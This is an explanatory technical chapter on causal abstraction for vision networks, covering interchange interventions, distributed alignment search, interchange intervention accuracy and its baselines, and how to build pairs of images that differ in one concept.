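# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions for testing concept-level models of vision networks

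## What a concept-level model of a vision network claims

A vision network is a program, learned from examples, that takes an image and returns a label, a number or a sentence. Causal abstraction is a theory for testing whether a short description in human concepts matches how such a network reaches its answer. For example, suppose a network must answer "same" if two objects match in both shape and colour, and "different" otherwise. If the image shows a red circle and a red square on a plain background, the right answer is "different".

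Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, trained networks on this task with 16 shapes and 16 colours, and wrote down a procedure that a network might follow. It extracts the shape and colour of each object, compares the shapes, compares the colours, and answers "same" only if both comparisons come out equal. As a graph:

```
shape_1  ──┐
           ├──> same_shape ───┐
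shape_2  ──┘                  │
                              ├──> answer
colour_1 ──┐                  │
           ├──> same_colour ──┘
colour_2 ──┘
```

This is a concept model, a small causal model whose variables are human concepts. It clearly solves the task, but a given network may not work this way. Anyone who uses the graph to describe the network makes some fairly strong claims about how it works. Some part of the network's internal state must encode the shape of the first object, and it must be possible to change that part without affecting the colour. The network must compare shapes separately from colours, and shape must affect the answer only through the shape comparison. The graph doesn't specify how the network gets from pixels to "circle".

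### Causal models and interventions

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values, plus one mechanism per variable. The mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of its parents, which are the variables with arrows pointing into it. For the graph above the mechanisms are:

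```
same_shape  = 1 if shape_1 = shape_2, else 0
same_colour = 1 if colour_1 = colour_2, else 0
answer      = "same" if same_shape = 1 and same_colour = 1,
              else "different"
```

Running the model means reading the four properties off the picture and computing from left to right. The red circle and the red square give same_shape = 0 and same_colour = 1, so the model outputs "different".

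An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant chosen by the experimenter. The variable's parents no longer influence it, but everything downstream follows the usual rules. Setting shape_1 to "square" makes same_shape 1 and changes the answer to "same", although the picture still shows a circle. Setting same_shape to 1 directly has the same effect on the answer. Setting colour_1 to "blue" doesn't change the answer, because the shapes already differed. This is also a prediction of the concept model, so a network that switched to "same" after this intervention would count against the model.

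A trained network fits the same definition. Each neuron is a variable whose value is a real number, and its mechanism is a weighted sum of earlier values followed by a fixed function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, write out a small network this way. They also note that an experimenter can measure and change every variable in a network with perfect precision, unlike in weather, brains and economies, where scientists also look for simple causal descriptions of complicated systems. The experimenter can stop the computation at some layer, overwrite some of the numbers, and let the rest run. Nothing else changes in the meantime, and the experimenter can repeat the run any number of times.

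In one sense, we already know the causal facts about a network, down to each weight, but we can't make sense of them in that form. ViT-Base, a standard vision network, has 86 million parameters, while the graph has seven variables. We still need to find out whether the seven-variable model is a faithful simplification of the network.

### Feature maps, tokens and the residual stream

To intervene on a network one has to know where its internal state lives, and this differs between the two main designs.

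A convolutional network slides small windows of learned weights, called kernels, across the image. At each position it computes the dot product of the kernel and the pixels underneath. The results form a feature map, a grid of numbers with high values where the kernel's pattern occurs. A layer has many kernels, so it produces a stack of maps, one per channel, which the next layer takes as input. Each map keeps the layout of the image, so numbers in the top left of the map come mainly from the top left of the image. An experimenter who wants to change what the network has computed about the circle can therefore start with the grid positions where the circle is.

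The correspondence between grid positions and image locations weakens with depth. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner et al., 2021) compared all channels at one grid position in the final block of a ResNet, a common convolutional network, with patches of the input. The similarity spread over a broad area of the image.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which first cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned matrix turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers in ViT-Base), and the network adds to it a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The resulting vectors are the patch tokens. The network places one extra vector, the CLS token, in front of them. This token corresponds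 to no part of the image, but it gathers information from the patches at each layer, and the classifier takes only its final value as input.

Each layer then does two things to the sequence z of token vectors:

```
z  <-  z + attention(norm(z))
z  <-  z + MLP(norm(z))
```

Here norm is a rescaling step. Attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens. It gives each token a weighted mixture of the other tokens' contents, with weights that depend on the tokens' contents. Several attention heads do this in parallel. The MLP, a small ordinary network, processes each token separately.

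Both lines add their result to what was there before, so the running vector of a token is the sum of its starting value and the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this sum the residual stream and described it as a channel through which the layers communicate. They worked on language models, but the description also applies to image networks. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, write the final CLS token of an image network as the same kind of sum.

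The important difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers for interventions is how early information from distant parts of the image can mix. Each unit in the low layers of a convolutional network depends on only a small neighbourhood of the image. Raghu and colleagues found that some attention heads in the lowest layers of a vision transformer already attend across the whole image. A patch token halfway up the network may therefore hold information about an object elsewhere in the image, even though in the last layer it still resembles its own patch more than any other.

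CLIP combines a vision network, called the image encoder, with a text encoder. The two are trained together so that an image and a fitting caption end up close to each other in a shared vector space. A vision-language model usually passes the output of a vision encoder through a small connecting network, the projector, into a large language model, which answers questions about the image in words. But Gemma-4-12B, one of the models in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), has no separate vision encoder and passes the embedded patches directly to the language model.

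### Why the usual evidence is not enough

A network can get every picture right without computing its answer the way the graph describes. Lepori and colleagues note that strikingly different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, and examples are easy to construct for this task. One network might give each object a single code for its shape-and-colour combination, 256 codes in all, and check whether the two codes match. Another might compute one overall mismatch between the two objects and answer "same" when it is zero. Both are right on every picture, but the graph is wrong about them because neither compares shapes separately from colours. Harder test images can rule out only some of these alternatives, since the mismatch network could also handle shapes absent from its training.

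A heat map, or saliency map, marks the pixels that most influenced the network's answer. In the example, it would presumably highlight both objects whether the graph or either rival described the network correctly. According to *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), such maps show which pixels are influential but not what those pixels represent.

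The maps may not even measure influence correctly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a network's learned weights with random ones and checking whether the maps change. A map that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the network learned, and according to the survey *xAI-CV* (2025), many methods still produce similar maps. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a class of popular methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can fail to beat random guessing for inferring how a model behaves.

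Even a map that highlights the correct region shows little about how a model reaches its answer. In the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a model that reads medical scans was tested on a set of chest X-rays. It attended to the correct region in 90.2% of cases and answered correctly in 61.2% of the same cases. The developers take this as a sign that the model does look at the finding. They may well be right, but when the model attends to the correct region and still answers incorrectly, the error occurs after that step, and the map doesn't show it.

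Linear probes come closer to testing a concept-level model, because they test for the concept itself. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a property, such as the shape of the first object, from the activity in some layer. If it succeeds on new images, the layer contains information from which the shape can be recovered. This does not show that the network has a shape variable, because probes can also succeed on untrained networks. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) tested probes on networks with random weights. Colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early convolutional network. In a second set of images, a probe read shape and texture from that layer with more than 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. The information was already in the pixels, and the untrained layers preserved it.

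A probe may also detect something other than its concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe on a ResNet50 to detect, for example, horses, and collected pictures without horses that it misclassified as horses. They then trained a second probe with those pictures as its positive examples. Across 148 concepts, these second probes, trained without any pictures of their concept, averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for normal probes and 50% for guessing. Much of what the normal horse probe detects must therefore be things that tend to appear with horses in photographs.

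Even a perfect probe would show only that information is present, not that the network uses it. The residual stream makes it quite likely that some information is present but unused, because what a layer writes there stays until a later layer removes it. The shape of an object can therefore remain readable long after the last step that depended on it. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) describes vision-language models that get questions about diagrams wrong although a probe can read the relevant facts from their internal states. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a transformer that counts objects and found readable tokens that had no influence on the answer. It also found the reverse, influential tokens that a probe could barely read.

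### What an intervention adds

Geiger, Harding and Icard list three conditions under which an internal state represents a property: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition. An intervention can test the other two because it makes the state disagree with the picture. If the network is shown a circle, and overwriting some of its internal values makes it answer as though it had been shown a square, then the network was using those values, and they now misrepresent the object.

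Interventions can also distinguish the graph from alternatives that give the same answers on ordinary pictures. Suppose the first picture still contains the red circle and the red square, and the first object in a second picture is a blue square. If only the first object's shape is copied from the second picture's run into the first, the graph predicts "same", because both objects are now red squares. In the network with one code per object, shape cannot be copied separately. Copying the code also copies the blue, so the answer stays "different".

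This does not yet rule out the network that computes one overall mismatch, which may well represent shape and colour separately before it compares them. To distinguish that network from the graph, we have to intervene later in the network, on the comparison, because an experiment supports only the parts of a concept model that someone has intervened on.

Researchers now apply the same reasoning to much looser concepts. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* that image encoders such as CLIP's recognise an abstract idea like "angry" through concrete things like fire. They traced which internal features feed into the abstract label, then intervened on the intermediate ones to check that the label depends on them.

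### What a test has to fix in advance

Before anyone can run such an experiment, four things have to be settled. *PLOT* (2026), a recent method paper, works with the same ingredients.

The concept model needs mechanisms explicit enough to produce a definite output after every intervention the experimenter plans to make. A description such as "the network compares the objects" is too vague for this.

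The model also needs an alignment, a hypothesis about which part of the network carries which variable. As a clear example, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues set a network's weights by hand so that it judges whether two pairs of shapes stand in the same relation. Four neurons in its first hidden layer carry the comparison within the first pair, the other four carry the comparison within the second, and the neurons in the next layer correspond to no variable. Experimenters don't know the alignment of a trained network beforehand, so they have to guess it or search for it. A failed test may mean that the concept model is wrong or that they looked in the wrong place. Lepori and colleagues narrowed the search by drawing each object so that it filled a known patch or a known block of four patches.

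The next step uses pairs of images, a base and a source. While the network processes the base image, the experimenter overwrites part of the network with the value that part took on the source image. Taking the value from a real run keeps that part in a state the network reaches on some input, whereas arbitrary numbers might not. The literature calls this operation an interchange intervention, or swap for short.

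The last requirement is a score, usually interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the concept model predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues observe that if base and source are always the same image, the swap changes nothing and the score reduces to ordinary accuracy. This also shows why correct answers alone are weak evidence.

For a concept model to be a causal abstraction of the network, intervening on the network and then translating its state into concepts must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the concept model. Interchange intervention accuracy checks this only at the final answer. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticizes this score for using a single output from the concept model and ignoring its variables, mechanisms and graph. Two concept models that predict the same answers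 for the chosen swaps therefore get the same score, even if they describe the intermediate steps differently.

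## How the test works: swaps, alignment search and agreement scores

The test performs the same experiment on the network and on the concept model, then compares their answers. The experiment is a swap, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define for any causal model M, base image b, source image s and variable V:

```
swap(M, b, s, V) = output of M on b, after setting V to the
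                   value that it takes when M runs on s
```

Let b show a red circle and a red square, and let s show a blue square and a green circle. For the concept model C, swap(C, b, s, shape_1) is "same". In the network, the alignment assigns one site to shape_1, and the swap copies the numbers at that site from the run on s into the run on b.

As far as V is concerned, the concept model C is an exact causal abstraction of the network N if

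```
swap(C, b, s, V) = k( swap(N, b, s, A(V)) )   for every b and every s
```

Here A(V) is the site aligned with V, and k turns the network's raw scores into an answer, usually by picking the highest. A single pair on which the two sides differ is enough to refute the claim. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the graded version:

```
IIA = (pairs (b, s) on which the two sides agree) / (all pairs)
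```

The pairs are ordered, since copying from s into b is a different experiment from copying from b into s. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of possible inputs. The hand-built shape network in *Causal Abstraction* takes four objects, each with one of three shapes, so it has 81 possible inputs. That gives 6,561 swaps for each of its two comparison variables, and 531,441 that set both at once, each from its own source. Geiger and colleagues could still check these in code. In the task with 16 shapes and 16 colours, two objects have 65,536 combinations of shape and colour even with their positions fixed, which makes more than four billion ordered pairs.

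In practice, researchers sample pairs, so the IIA they report has a margin of error. With 400 randomly chosen swaps and a true IIA of 80%, the standard error is two percentage points. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) studies evaluations whose statistical guarantees still hold if the experimenter decides during the test which swaps to run next and when to stop.

### A network that computes AND

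Geiger and colleagues illustrate all this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and should answer "true" only if both are true:

```
h1     = 0.45 x1 + 0.05 x2
h2     = 0.05 x1 + 0.50 x2
output = h1 + h2 - 1          ("true" if above 0)
```

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
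| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | false |

All four answers are right. The concept model has a variable V1 that copies the first input, a variable V2 that copies the second, and an output that is true if both variables are true. The natural alignment pairs V1 with h1 and V2 with h2.

Now suppose (0, 1) is the base, (1, 0) is the source, and we swap V1. In the concept model, V1 becomes true and V2 stays true, so the answer is "true". In the network, h1 becomes 0.45 and h2 stays at 0.50. The output is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, so the network's answer is "false" and the swap fails.

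Each of the two variables has 16 ordered pairs, for 32 swaps in all. The concept model predicts "false" for 24 of them, and the network's output matches every time. It predicts "true" for the other eight, and the network's output matches only for the two in which base and source are both (1, 1), where the swap changes nothing. The other six fail, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. Of those six, two end at −0.05 and four end at exactly 0, which counts as "false" under the rule above. If 0 counted as "true", the IIA would be 93.75%.

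The weights explain the failures. Each hidden unit mostly carries one input but also picks up 0.05 from the other. The two main weights add up to only 0.95, so on (1, 1) the network needs these small contributions to pass the threshold of 1, and a swap can remove one or both. The network therefore doesn't hold the two inputs in separate variables that it can combine freely, although this can't be seen from its answers. One training update on a failing swap brought the network to 100%.

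### Exact and approximate abstraction

The equation above compares only final answers. The definition in *Causal Abstraction* is stricter, because it compares the values of all the variables. An alignment there has two parts. One assigns a separate group of neurons to each concept variable, and may leave some neurons over. The other translates the values of each group into values of its variable. Together they give a function τ, which translates a whole network state into concepts, and a function ω, which does the same for interventions. The abstraction is exact if

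```
τ( state of N under intervention i ) = state of C under ω(i)
```

for every intervention i that ω can translate.

Geiger and colleagues derive the translation from ordinary runs. In the AND network, h1 takes the values 0.50 and 0.45 when the first input is true, so both translate to "true", and 0.05 and 0 both translate to "false". This merges states that the network may treat differently. h1 never takes a value such as 0.3, so that value has no translation, and an experiment that set h1 to it would have no counterpart in the concept model. If two inputs produce identical neuron values but different concept values, no translation exists, and the alignment fails before any swaps.

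*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) points out that the standard definition of causal abstraction allows some neurons to be left out of the alignment, and that most methods assume without testing that these neurons don't matter. Researchers can test this assumption by intervening on those neurons and checking that the computation stays the same.

Trained networks almost never meet the exact definition, so the theory has an approximate one. It needs three choices:

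- Sim, a function that compares the translated network state with the state of the concept model and returns a number;
- P, a probability distribution over interventions, which says how much each one counts;
- S, a statistic that summarises the results, such as the mean.

```
score = S, over i drawn from P, of
        Sim( τ(state of N under i), state of C under ω(i) )
```

If the score is above a cutoff η, C is an η-approximate abstraction of N. IIA is the special case in which Sim is 1 when the outputs match and 0 otherwise, P covers the swaps, and S is the mean. By this standard, the AND model is a 0.8-approximate abstraction of its network but not a 0.9-approximate one. An older definition, by Beckers and colleagues, uses the worst result across interventions instead of the average, so one clear failure counts as much as six.

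IIA depends heavily on the choice of P. The AND network scores 25% if P gives weight only to the eight swaps for which the concept model predicts "true", and 100% if P gives weight only to the other 24. The network and the alignment are the same in both cases, so an IIA means little without a description of the swaps used to compute it.

### Swaps in a rotated space

So far we have assumed that each concept variable has its own neurons. Training does not favor this arrangement, and one neuron often contributes to several concepts. *Parasite Features* (2026) contrasts the strict definition, which requires a set of neurons whose swaps agree for every pair, with looser ones that let the network encode the information latently. The looser definitions need a different kind of swap that can act on a direction in the activity of many neurons.

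Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a second AND network. Its hidden layer rotates the input by 20 degrees:

```
h1     = 0.94 x1 - 0.34 x2
h2     = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2
output = h1 + h2 - 1.8        ("true" if above 0)
```

This network also gives the correct output for all four inputs. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the concept model predicts "true" when V1 is swapped again. The base run has h = (−0.34, 0.94) and the source run has h = (0.60, 1.28). Copying only h1 from the source into the base run gives h = (0.60, 0.94) and an output of −0.26, which means "false".

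The information is all there, but it lies at an angle to the neurons. The experimenter can undo the rotation first:

```
y1 =  0.94 h1 + 0.34 h2
y2 = -0.34 h1 + 0.94 h2
```

In these coordinates the base run is (0, 1) and the source run is (1, 1), the same values as their inputs. Replacing the base run's y1 with the source run's gives (1, 1). Rotating back gives h = (0.60, 1.28) and an output of 0.08, which counts as "true", as predicted. Two of the 32 swaps on single neurons fail, but none fail in the rotated coordinates, so the concept model was right and the first alignment was wrong.

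In general, let h_b and h_s be the activity of a layer in the base run and in the source run. A distributed swap replaces h_b with

```
h_new = R^T [ (1 - m) * (R h_b)  +  m * (R h_s) ]
```

R is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates (and perhaps reflects) a vector without changing its length, and its transpose R^T reverses this. The mask m has a 1 for each coordinate to replace and a 0 for each coordinate to keep, and * multiplies entry by entry. If R is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to an ordinary swap of chosen neurons. With several source images, each supplies its own block of coordinates.

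### Distributed alignment search

For the toy network, one can find the right rotation by looking at the weights, but this isn't feasible for a layer with 768 numbers. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the 2023 paper introduced, learns the rotation by gradient descent.

1. Take a trained network that does the task well, and freeze its weights.
2. Choose a site, a concept variable and a number of coordinates to replace.
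3. Draw base and source images, and use the concept model to compute the answer that each swap should produce. This answer is the training label.
4. Start with a random orthogonal matrix R. Run the network on both images, make the distributed swap, and let the network finish.
5. Compute the loss and change R a little to reduce it, using a parameterisation that keeps R orthogonal. Repeat over many pairs.
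6. Fix R and measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

The loss is the cross-entropy between the network's answer after the swap and the label:

```
loss(R) = - sum over pairs (b, s) of
            log( probability that N gives to the answer
                 swap(C, b, s, V), after the distributed swap )
```

Since the network's weights never change, R can only pick out directions that the network already has. It can still pick them for the wrong reasons, which is why step 6 matters. Geiger and colleagues skip that step in the original paper's tables, where they report IIA on the training pairs from the best of three runs.

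Their main experiment used a network that judges whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, so that (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are both "true". They compared three concept models, all of which solve the task perfectly. For the model that computes both equalities and then compares them, DAS reached 100% agreement in the first layer, while the best alignment to groups of neurons found by brute-force search reached 60%. A model with a variable for the left equality alone reached 99%, as expected if the first model is right. But a model whose only variable is the identity of the first object never got above 55%, close to guessing. So DAS doesn't give every hypothesis a high score, at least in a network this small (16 or 32 neurons per layer).

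A perfect score also doesn't show exactly what the site contains. In a second experiment, on a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a 100% alignment for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside the subspace they had found, and it isolated the identity of a single word with an IIA of 97% or 98%. The site apparently held the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation. The same check on the equality network gave 51%, so that network does seem to have computed the equality itself.

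A newer method, *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, needs less supervision than DAS. It trains without curated pairs of inputs and uses the model's own output distribution as its target. On a published benchmark, at its best layer, it matches or beats DAS in all but two comparisons, where it trails by about a point.

### Learning how many dimensions to replace

DAS leaves the number of coordinates to the experimenter. If it is too small, the swap misses part of the variable, and if it is too large, it drags other information along. A layer with 1,024 numbers would in principle need 1,024 separate searches. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number together with the rotation. It gives each variable an interval of coordinates whose two ends are trainable, and replaces the mask of zeros and ones with a soft one:

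```
m_k = sigmoid( (k - lower) / β ) × sigmoid( (upper - k) / β )
```

The sigmoid function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and k is the coordinate's position. The temperature β controls how soft the interval's edges are. Suppose a layer has four coordinates and the interval runs from 0 to 2.5. With β = 1, the mask is (0.60, 0.55, 0.36, 0.18), so every coordinate becomes a blend of base and source, and gradient descent can move the edges in the direction that helps. With β = 0.1, the mask is (1.00, 0.99, 0.01, 0.00), which is nearly an ordinary swap of the first two coordinates. Wu and colleagues lower β gradually during training and round the mask to zeros and ones for the evaluation.

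They applied this to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model, which had to say whether a price lies between two bounds. In successful runs, the method assigned each variable 5–10% of the layer's dimensions. Where it found nothing to align, the range of assigned dimensions shrank to zero.

DAS can also fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carried digit in addition. It compared three training runs on one set of pairs, froze the best intervention, and tested it on new problems. The swaps produced the predicted sum in 1.6% of cases for one version of the model and 12.5% for another. The models may still encode the carried digit in a way that no rotation can isolate.

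### Reading a score

Whether an IIA of 70% is good depends on what a worthless alignment would score on the same swaps. With two equally frequent answers, guessing scores 50%. In the addition experiment, where the model had to produce one particular number, guessing scores close to 0%, so even 12.5% is above chance. If the predicted answers are unbalanced, a network that always gives the most common one does better than guessing. In the first AND example, a network that always answers "false" scores 75%, so 81.25% is only 6.25 points better.

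An intervention that has no effect can also score well. Suppose an experimenter tests shape_1 in the same-different task with 100 swaps. In 60 of them, the two base objects differ in colour, so the answer should be "different" regardless of shape. In another 20, the colours match, but the shapes differ both before and after the swap. Only the last 20 swaps should change the answer. If the network answers correctly on the base images, swapping at a site that doesn't affect its output will leave every answer unchanged and score 80%. An alignment that scores 90% may have succeeded in just half of the 20 cases where the answer should change. It is safer to report those cases separately or to balance the set. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind on language models, balances the set in one of its tasks, so that half of the swaps should change the answer.

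Wu and colleagues tested four concept models of the price task and measured a baseline for each by replacing the learned rotation with a random one. For the two models that check the amount against one or both bounds, the random rotation gave about 50% agreement, and the learned one reached 90% and 86%. For the other two, the random rotation gave about 60%, and the learned one reached only 70% and 72%, which could be mistaken for partial success without the baseline.

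A stricter control is to run the whole search on an untrained network. Geiger and colleagues tried this on networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Wu and colleagues got an IIA of up to 69% on a randomly initialised language model, where always giving the most frequent answer would score 66%. That alignment's IIA dropped to 0% when they changed the instructions or the inputs, while the alignments in the trained model carried over almost intact. DAS can evidently exploit accidental structure in a large network, and testing on held-out pairs of the same kind may not reveal this. More flexible alignments are more prone to this problem, and there are proofs that some of them succeed trivially.

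The network's own mistakes also limit how high the score can go. If it answers 85% of ordinary questions correctly, a correct concept model of the task will usually get an IIA of about 85%. Alpaca's IIA of 90% was above its task accuracy of 85%, which is possible when a swap happens to repair an error. Mueller and colleagues avoid the problem by discarding every pair in which the model gets the base or the source wrong. Another check is to copy a run into itself, as *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) did with a multimodal model. The model kept its original answer in all 128 trials, so the copying itself did no damage, but only 112 of those answers were correct, so a swap that changed nothing would score 87.5% against the correct answers.

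Another useful comparison is to swap the whole vector at a site, without rotating it or choosing coordinates. Overwriting every token in one layer of a vision transformer turns the rest of the base run into the source run, so the network gives the source image's answer. Any concept model that predicts the source's answer then scores 100%, even though the swap hasn't isolated any variable. In *MIB*'s tests on multiple-choice questions, whole-vector swaps in the language model Gemma-2 reached 100% at the best layer for the variable "which answer token to output", compared with 97% for DAS. For the variable "position of the right answer", the swap has to take the position from the source but keep the base's answer letters, and whole-vector swaps reached 77% compared with 93% for DAS. Only the second comparison suggests that DAS has separated one variable from the rest.

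The red circle and its source image at the start of this section are a demanding test for the same reason. The correct answer for both images is "different", but the concept model predicts "same" after the swap, an answer that an intervention can't produce by changing nothing or by copying everything from the source.

IIA counts matches, so it ignores how close a miss was. Many experiments therefore measure the probability of the predicted answer, or the difference between the raw scores of two answers. Suppose there are two possible answers, and every swap at one site gives the predicted answer a probability of 0.45, while at another site half the swaps give it 0.9 and half give it 0. The average probability is 0.45 at both sites, but the IIA is 0% at the first and 50% at the second. Both kinds of score fit the approximate definition, with a different choice of Sim.

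A graded score can pick up effects that a count misses, but these need not be the effects that the concept model predicts. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* copied the result of the first step of a spatial problem into another problem and checked whether that problem's second step used it. In 384 swaps, the model never gave the predicted answer. The swaps slightly lowered the log-probability of the original answer, by 0.05 on average, but did not clearly change that of the predicted answer, so they disturbed the model without passing on the intermediate result.

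Graded scores can also be too high. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, noticed that in published work on language models, swapping a learned part of a layer's activity often changes the output more than swapping all of it. The rest of the activity may be offsetting the part's effect, whereas earlier researchers tended to read the larger change as a sign that the method had isolated the concept cleanly. For example, suppose the score of an answer is 3a + 2c, where a and c are two coordinates of the activity, and the source run has a higher by 1 and c lower by 1. Swapping both coordinates raises the score by 3 − 2 = 1, while swapping a alone raises it by 3. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, a part's effect exceeds the whole's exactly when swapping the rest would move the output in the opposite direction.

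Cross-entropy, the usual DAS loss, keeps falling as the shift grows, so training favours such directions. In one of their examples, a direction learned this way in a small language model reading film reviews moved the output three times as far as changing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input. IIA tends to hide the problem because, if the whole-vector swap is already enough to change the answer, a shift three times as large still counts as one match.

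## Building pairs of images that differ in one concept

What a swap can test depends on its two images, which is why making them takes up much of the work in these experiments. Changing one concept is fairly easy in text. In "The puppy lies on the grass", an experimenter can replace "puppy" with "goat", and if the two words take up the same number of tokens, every other token stays the same and keeps its position. Still, *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) points out that even a minor edit to text can drastically change its meaning. In a photograph, though, changing the puppy to a goat alters thousands of pixels. The goat has a different outline, so it hides different parts of the grass and casts a different shadow, and it probably isn't lying in the same spot.

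Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, write an image as a function of two things:

```
x = α(z, w)
```

Here α generates an image from z, a list of named concepts, and w, everything else in the image, such as the background. The ideal pair is α(z, w) and α(z', w), where z' differs from z in one concept. This pair can be made exactly when a program draws the images, because α is then known, but α is unknown for photographs. The framework also assumes that z and w are independent, and photographs tend to violate this because, for example, goats and puppies appear against different backgrounds. A swap meant to copy "goat" may then also copy some of the mountainside, which makes it hard to tell which of the two changed the network's answer.

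### What a pair has to do

The swap should change only the concept under test. The concept must have a clear value in both images so that the concept model has a definite output after the swap. That output should differ from the model's output for the source image, so that merely copying the source's final output fails the test.

This last requirement conflicts with the obvious way of making pairs, which is to change only one concept. If the base and the source differ only in the shape of the first object, copying that shape into the base gives exactly the source's combination of concepts, so the concept model always predicts the source's answer. The source therefore has to differ from the base in other concepts too. A third image should differ from the base only in the copied concept, and after the interchange the network should answer as it would for this image. It's worth making this image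 as well, to check that the network answers correctly when given it directly.

The table shows some pairs for the same-different task, where the swap copies the shape of the first object.

| Base image | Source image | Predicted answer | Value of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square ("different") | red square, red square ("same") | "same" | Weak: copying the whole source also gives "same" |
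| red circle, red square ("different") | blue square, green circle ("different") | "same" | Good: neither image has this answer |
| green square, green square ("same") | red circle, red circle ("same") | "different" | Good: tests the opposite change |
| red circle, blue square ("different") | green square, green circle ("different") | "different" | Control only: a swap without any effect passes |
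| red circle, red square ("different") | half-hidden object, green circle (unclear) | none | Bad: the copied shape has no clear value |

When a task has only two possible answers, the base and source in a good pair must share an answer, and the swap should reverse it. A set of pairs should include reversals in both directions, because otherwise a swap that always pushes the network towards "same" could get a high score.

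For some questions, such as "What shape is the object?", the concept is the answer, so no pair of images can separate the two. Swaps can still show where in the network the information is, but they can't distinguish a shape variable from an answer the network is ready to output.

### Drawn scenes

Drawing the images gives the most control. For *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, a study of how these models pass information from the image to the answer, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) drew six shapes in six colours, all at a fixed size with a black outline, and placed them on a 3 × 3 grid with a white background. The two images in a pair had the same colour and position when the question was about shape, and the same shape and colour when it was about position. Each task had 400 images, and the model Qwen3-VL-4B answered correctly for all of them.

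The main drawback of drawn images is that a network may work differently on photographs. In one experiment, Salazar and colleagues asked a model where an object was in the image. They copied the internal states of all the question's tokens, in every layer, from the source run into the base run and left the image tokens alone. On 200 pairs of drawings, the answer always matched the base image. On 1,770 pairs of photographs, it matched the source image in 89.9% of cases. Testing only the drawings would have suggested that the model doesn't use the question's tokens to carry the object's position.

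For vision transformers, it also helps to align the objects with the patches, as Lepori and colleagues did. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an object 32 pixels wide and high fills exactly four patches if it starts on a patch boundary. If it is moved eight pixels right and eight down, it touches nine patches, and eight of those also contain background, which a swap would copy. Aligning objects with the grid avoids this but limits them to a few sizes and positions. It also controls only where information about the object enters the network, not where attention moves it afterwards.

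### Photographs without edits

For questions about left and right, mirroring a photograph is enough to make a pair. If a dog is to the left of a cat, mirroring puts it on the right and reverses the correct answer, while the objects and the way they overlap stay the same. Salazar and colleagues did this for questions about an object's position in the image and its position relative to another object. They kept a pair only if the model answered both versions correctly. For Qwen3-VL-4B, this left 1,770 of 1,908 pairs for position in the image and 959 of 990 for relative position.

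Flipped images are easy to make, and Salazar and colleagues report similar accuracy on the original and mirrored images. But limiting the questions to left and right may leave out the harder ones. On one set of photographs, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 55.6% of all position questions correctly, compared with 95.2% in the version with only left-right questions and their mirror images. A flip also changes more than one concept. Both objects move, the background reverses, and nearly every patch shows a different piece of the scene. If a swap at a site changes the answer from "left" to "right", the site may hold the relation between the dog and the cat, or just the position of the dog. The predicted answer is always the source image's answer, so these pairs have the weakness described in the table's first row.

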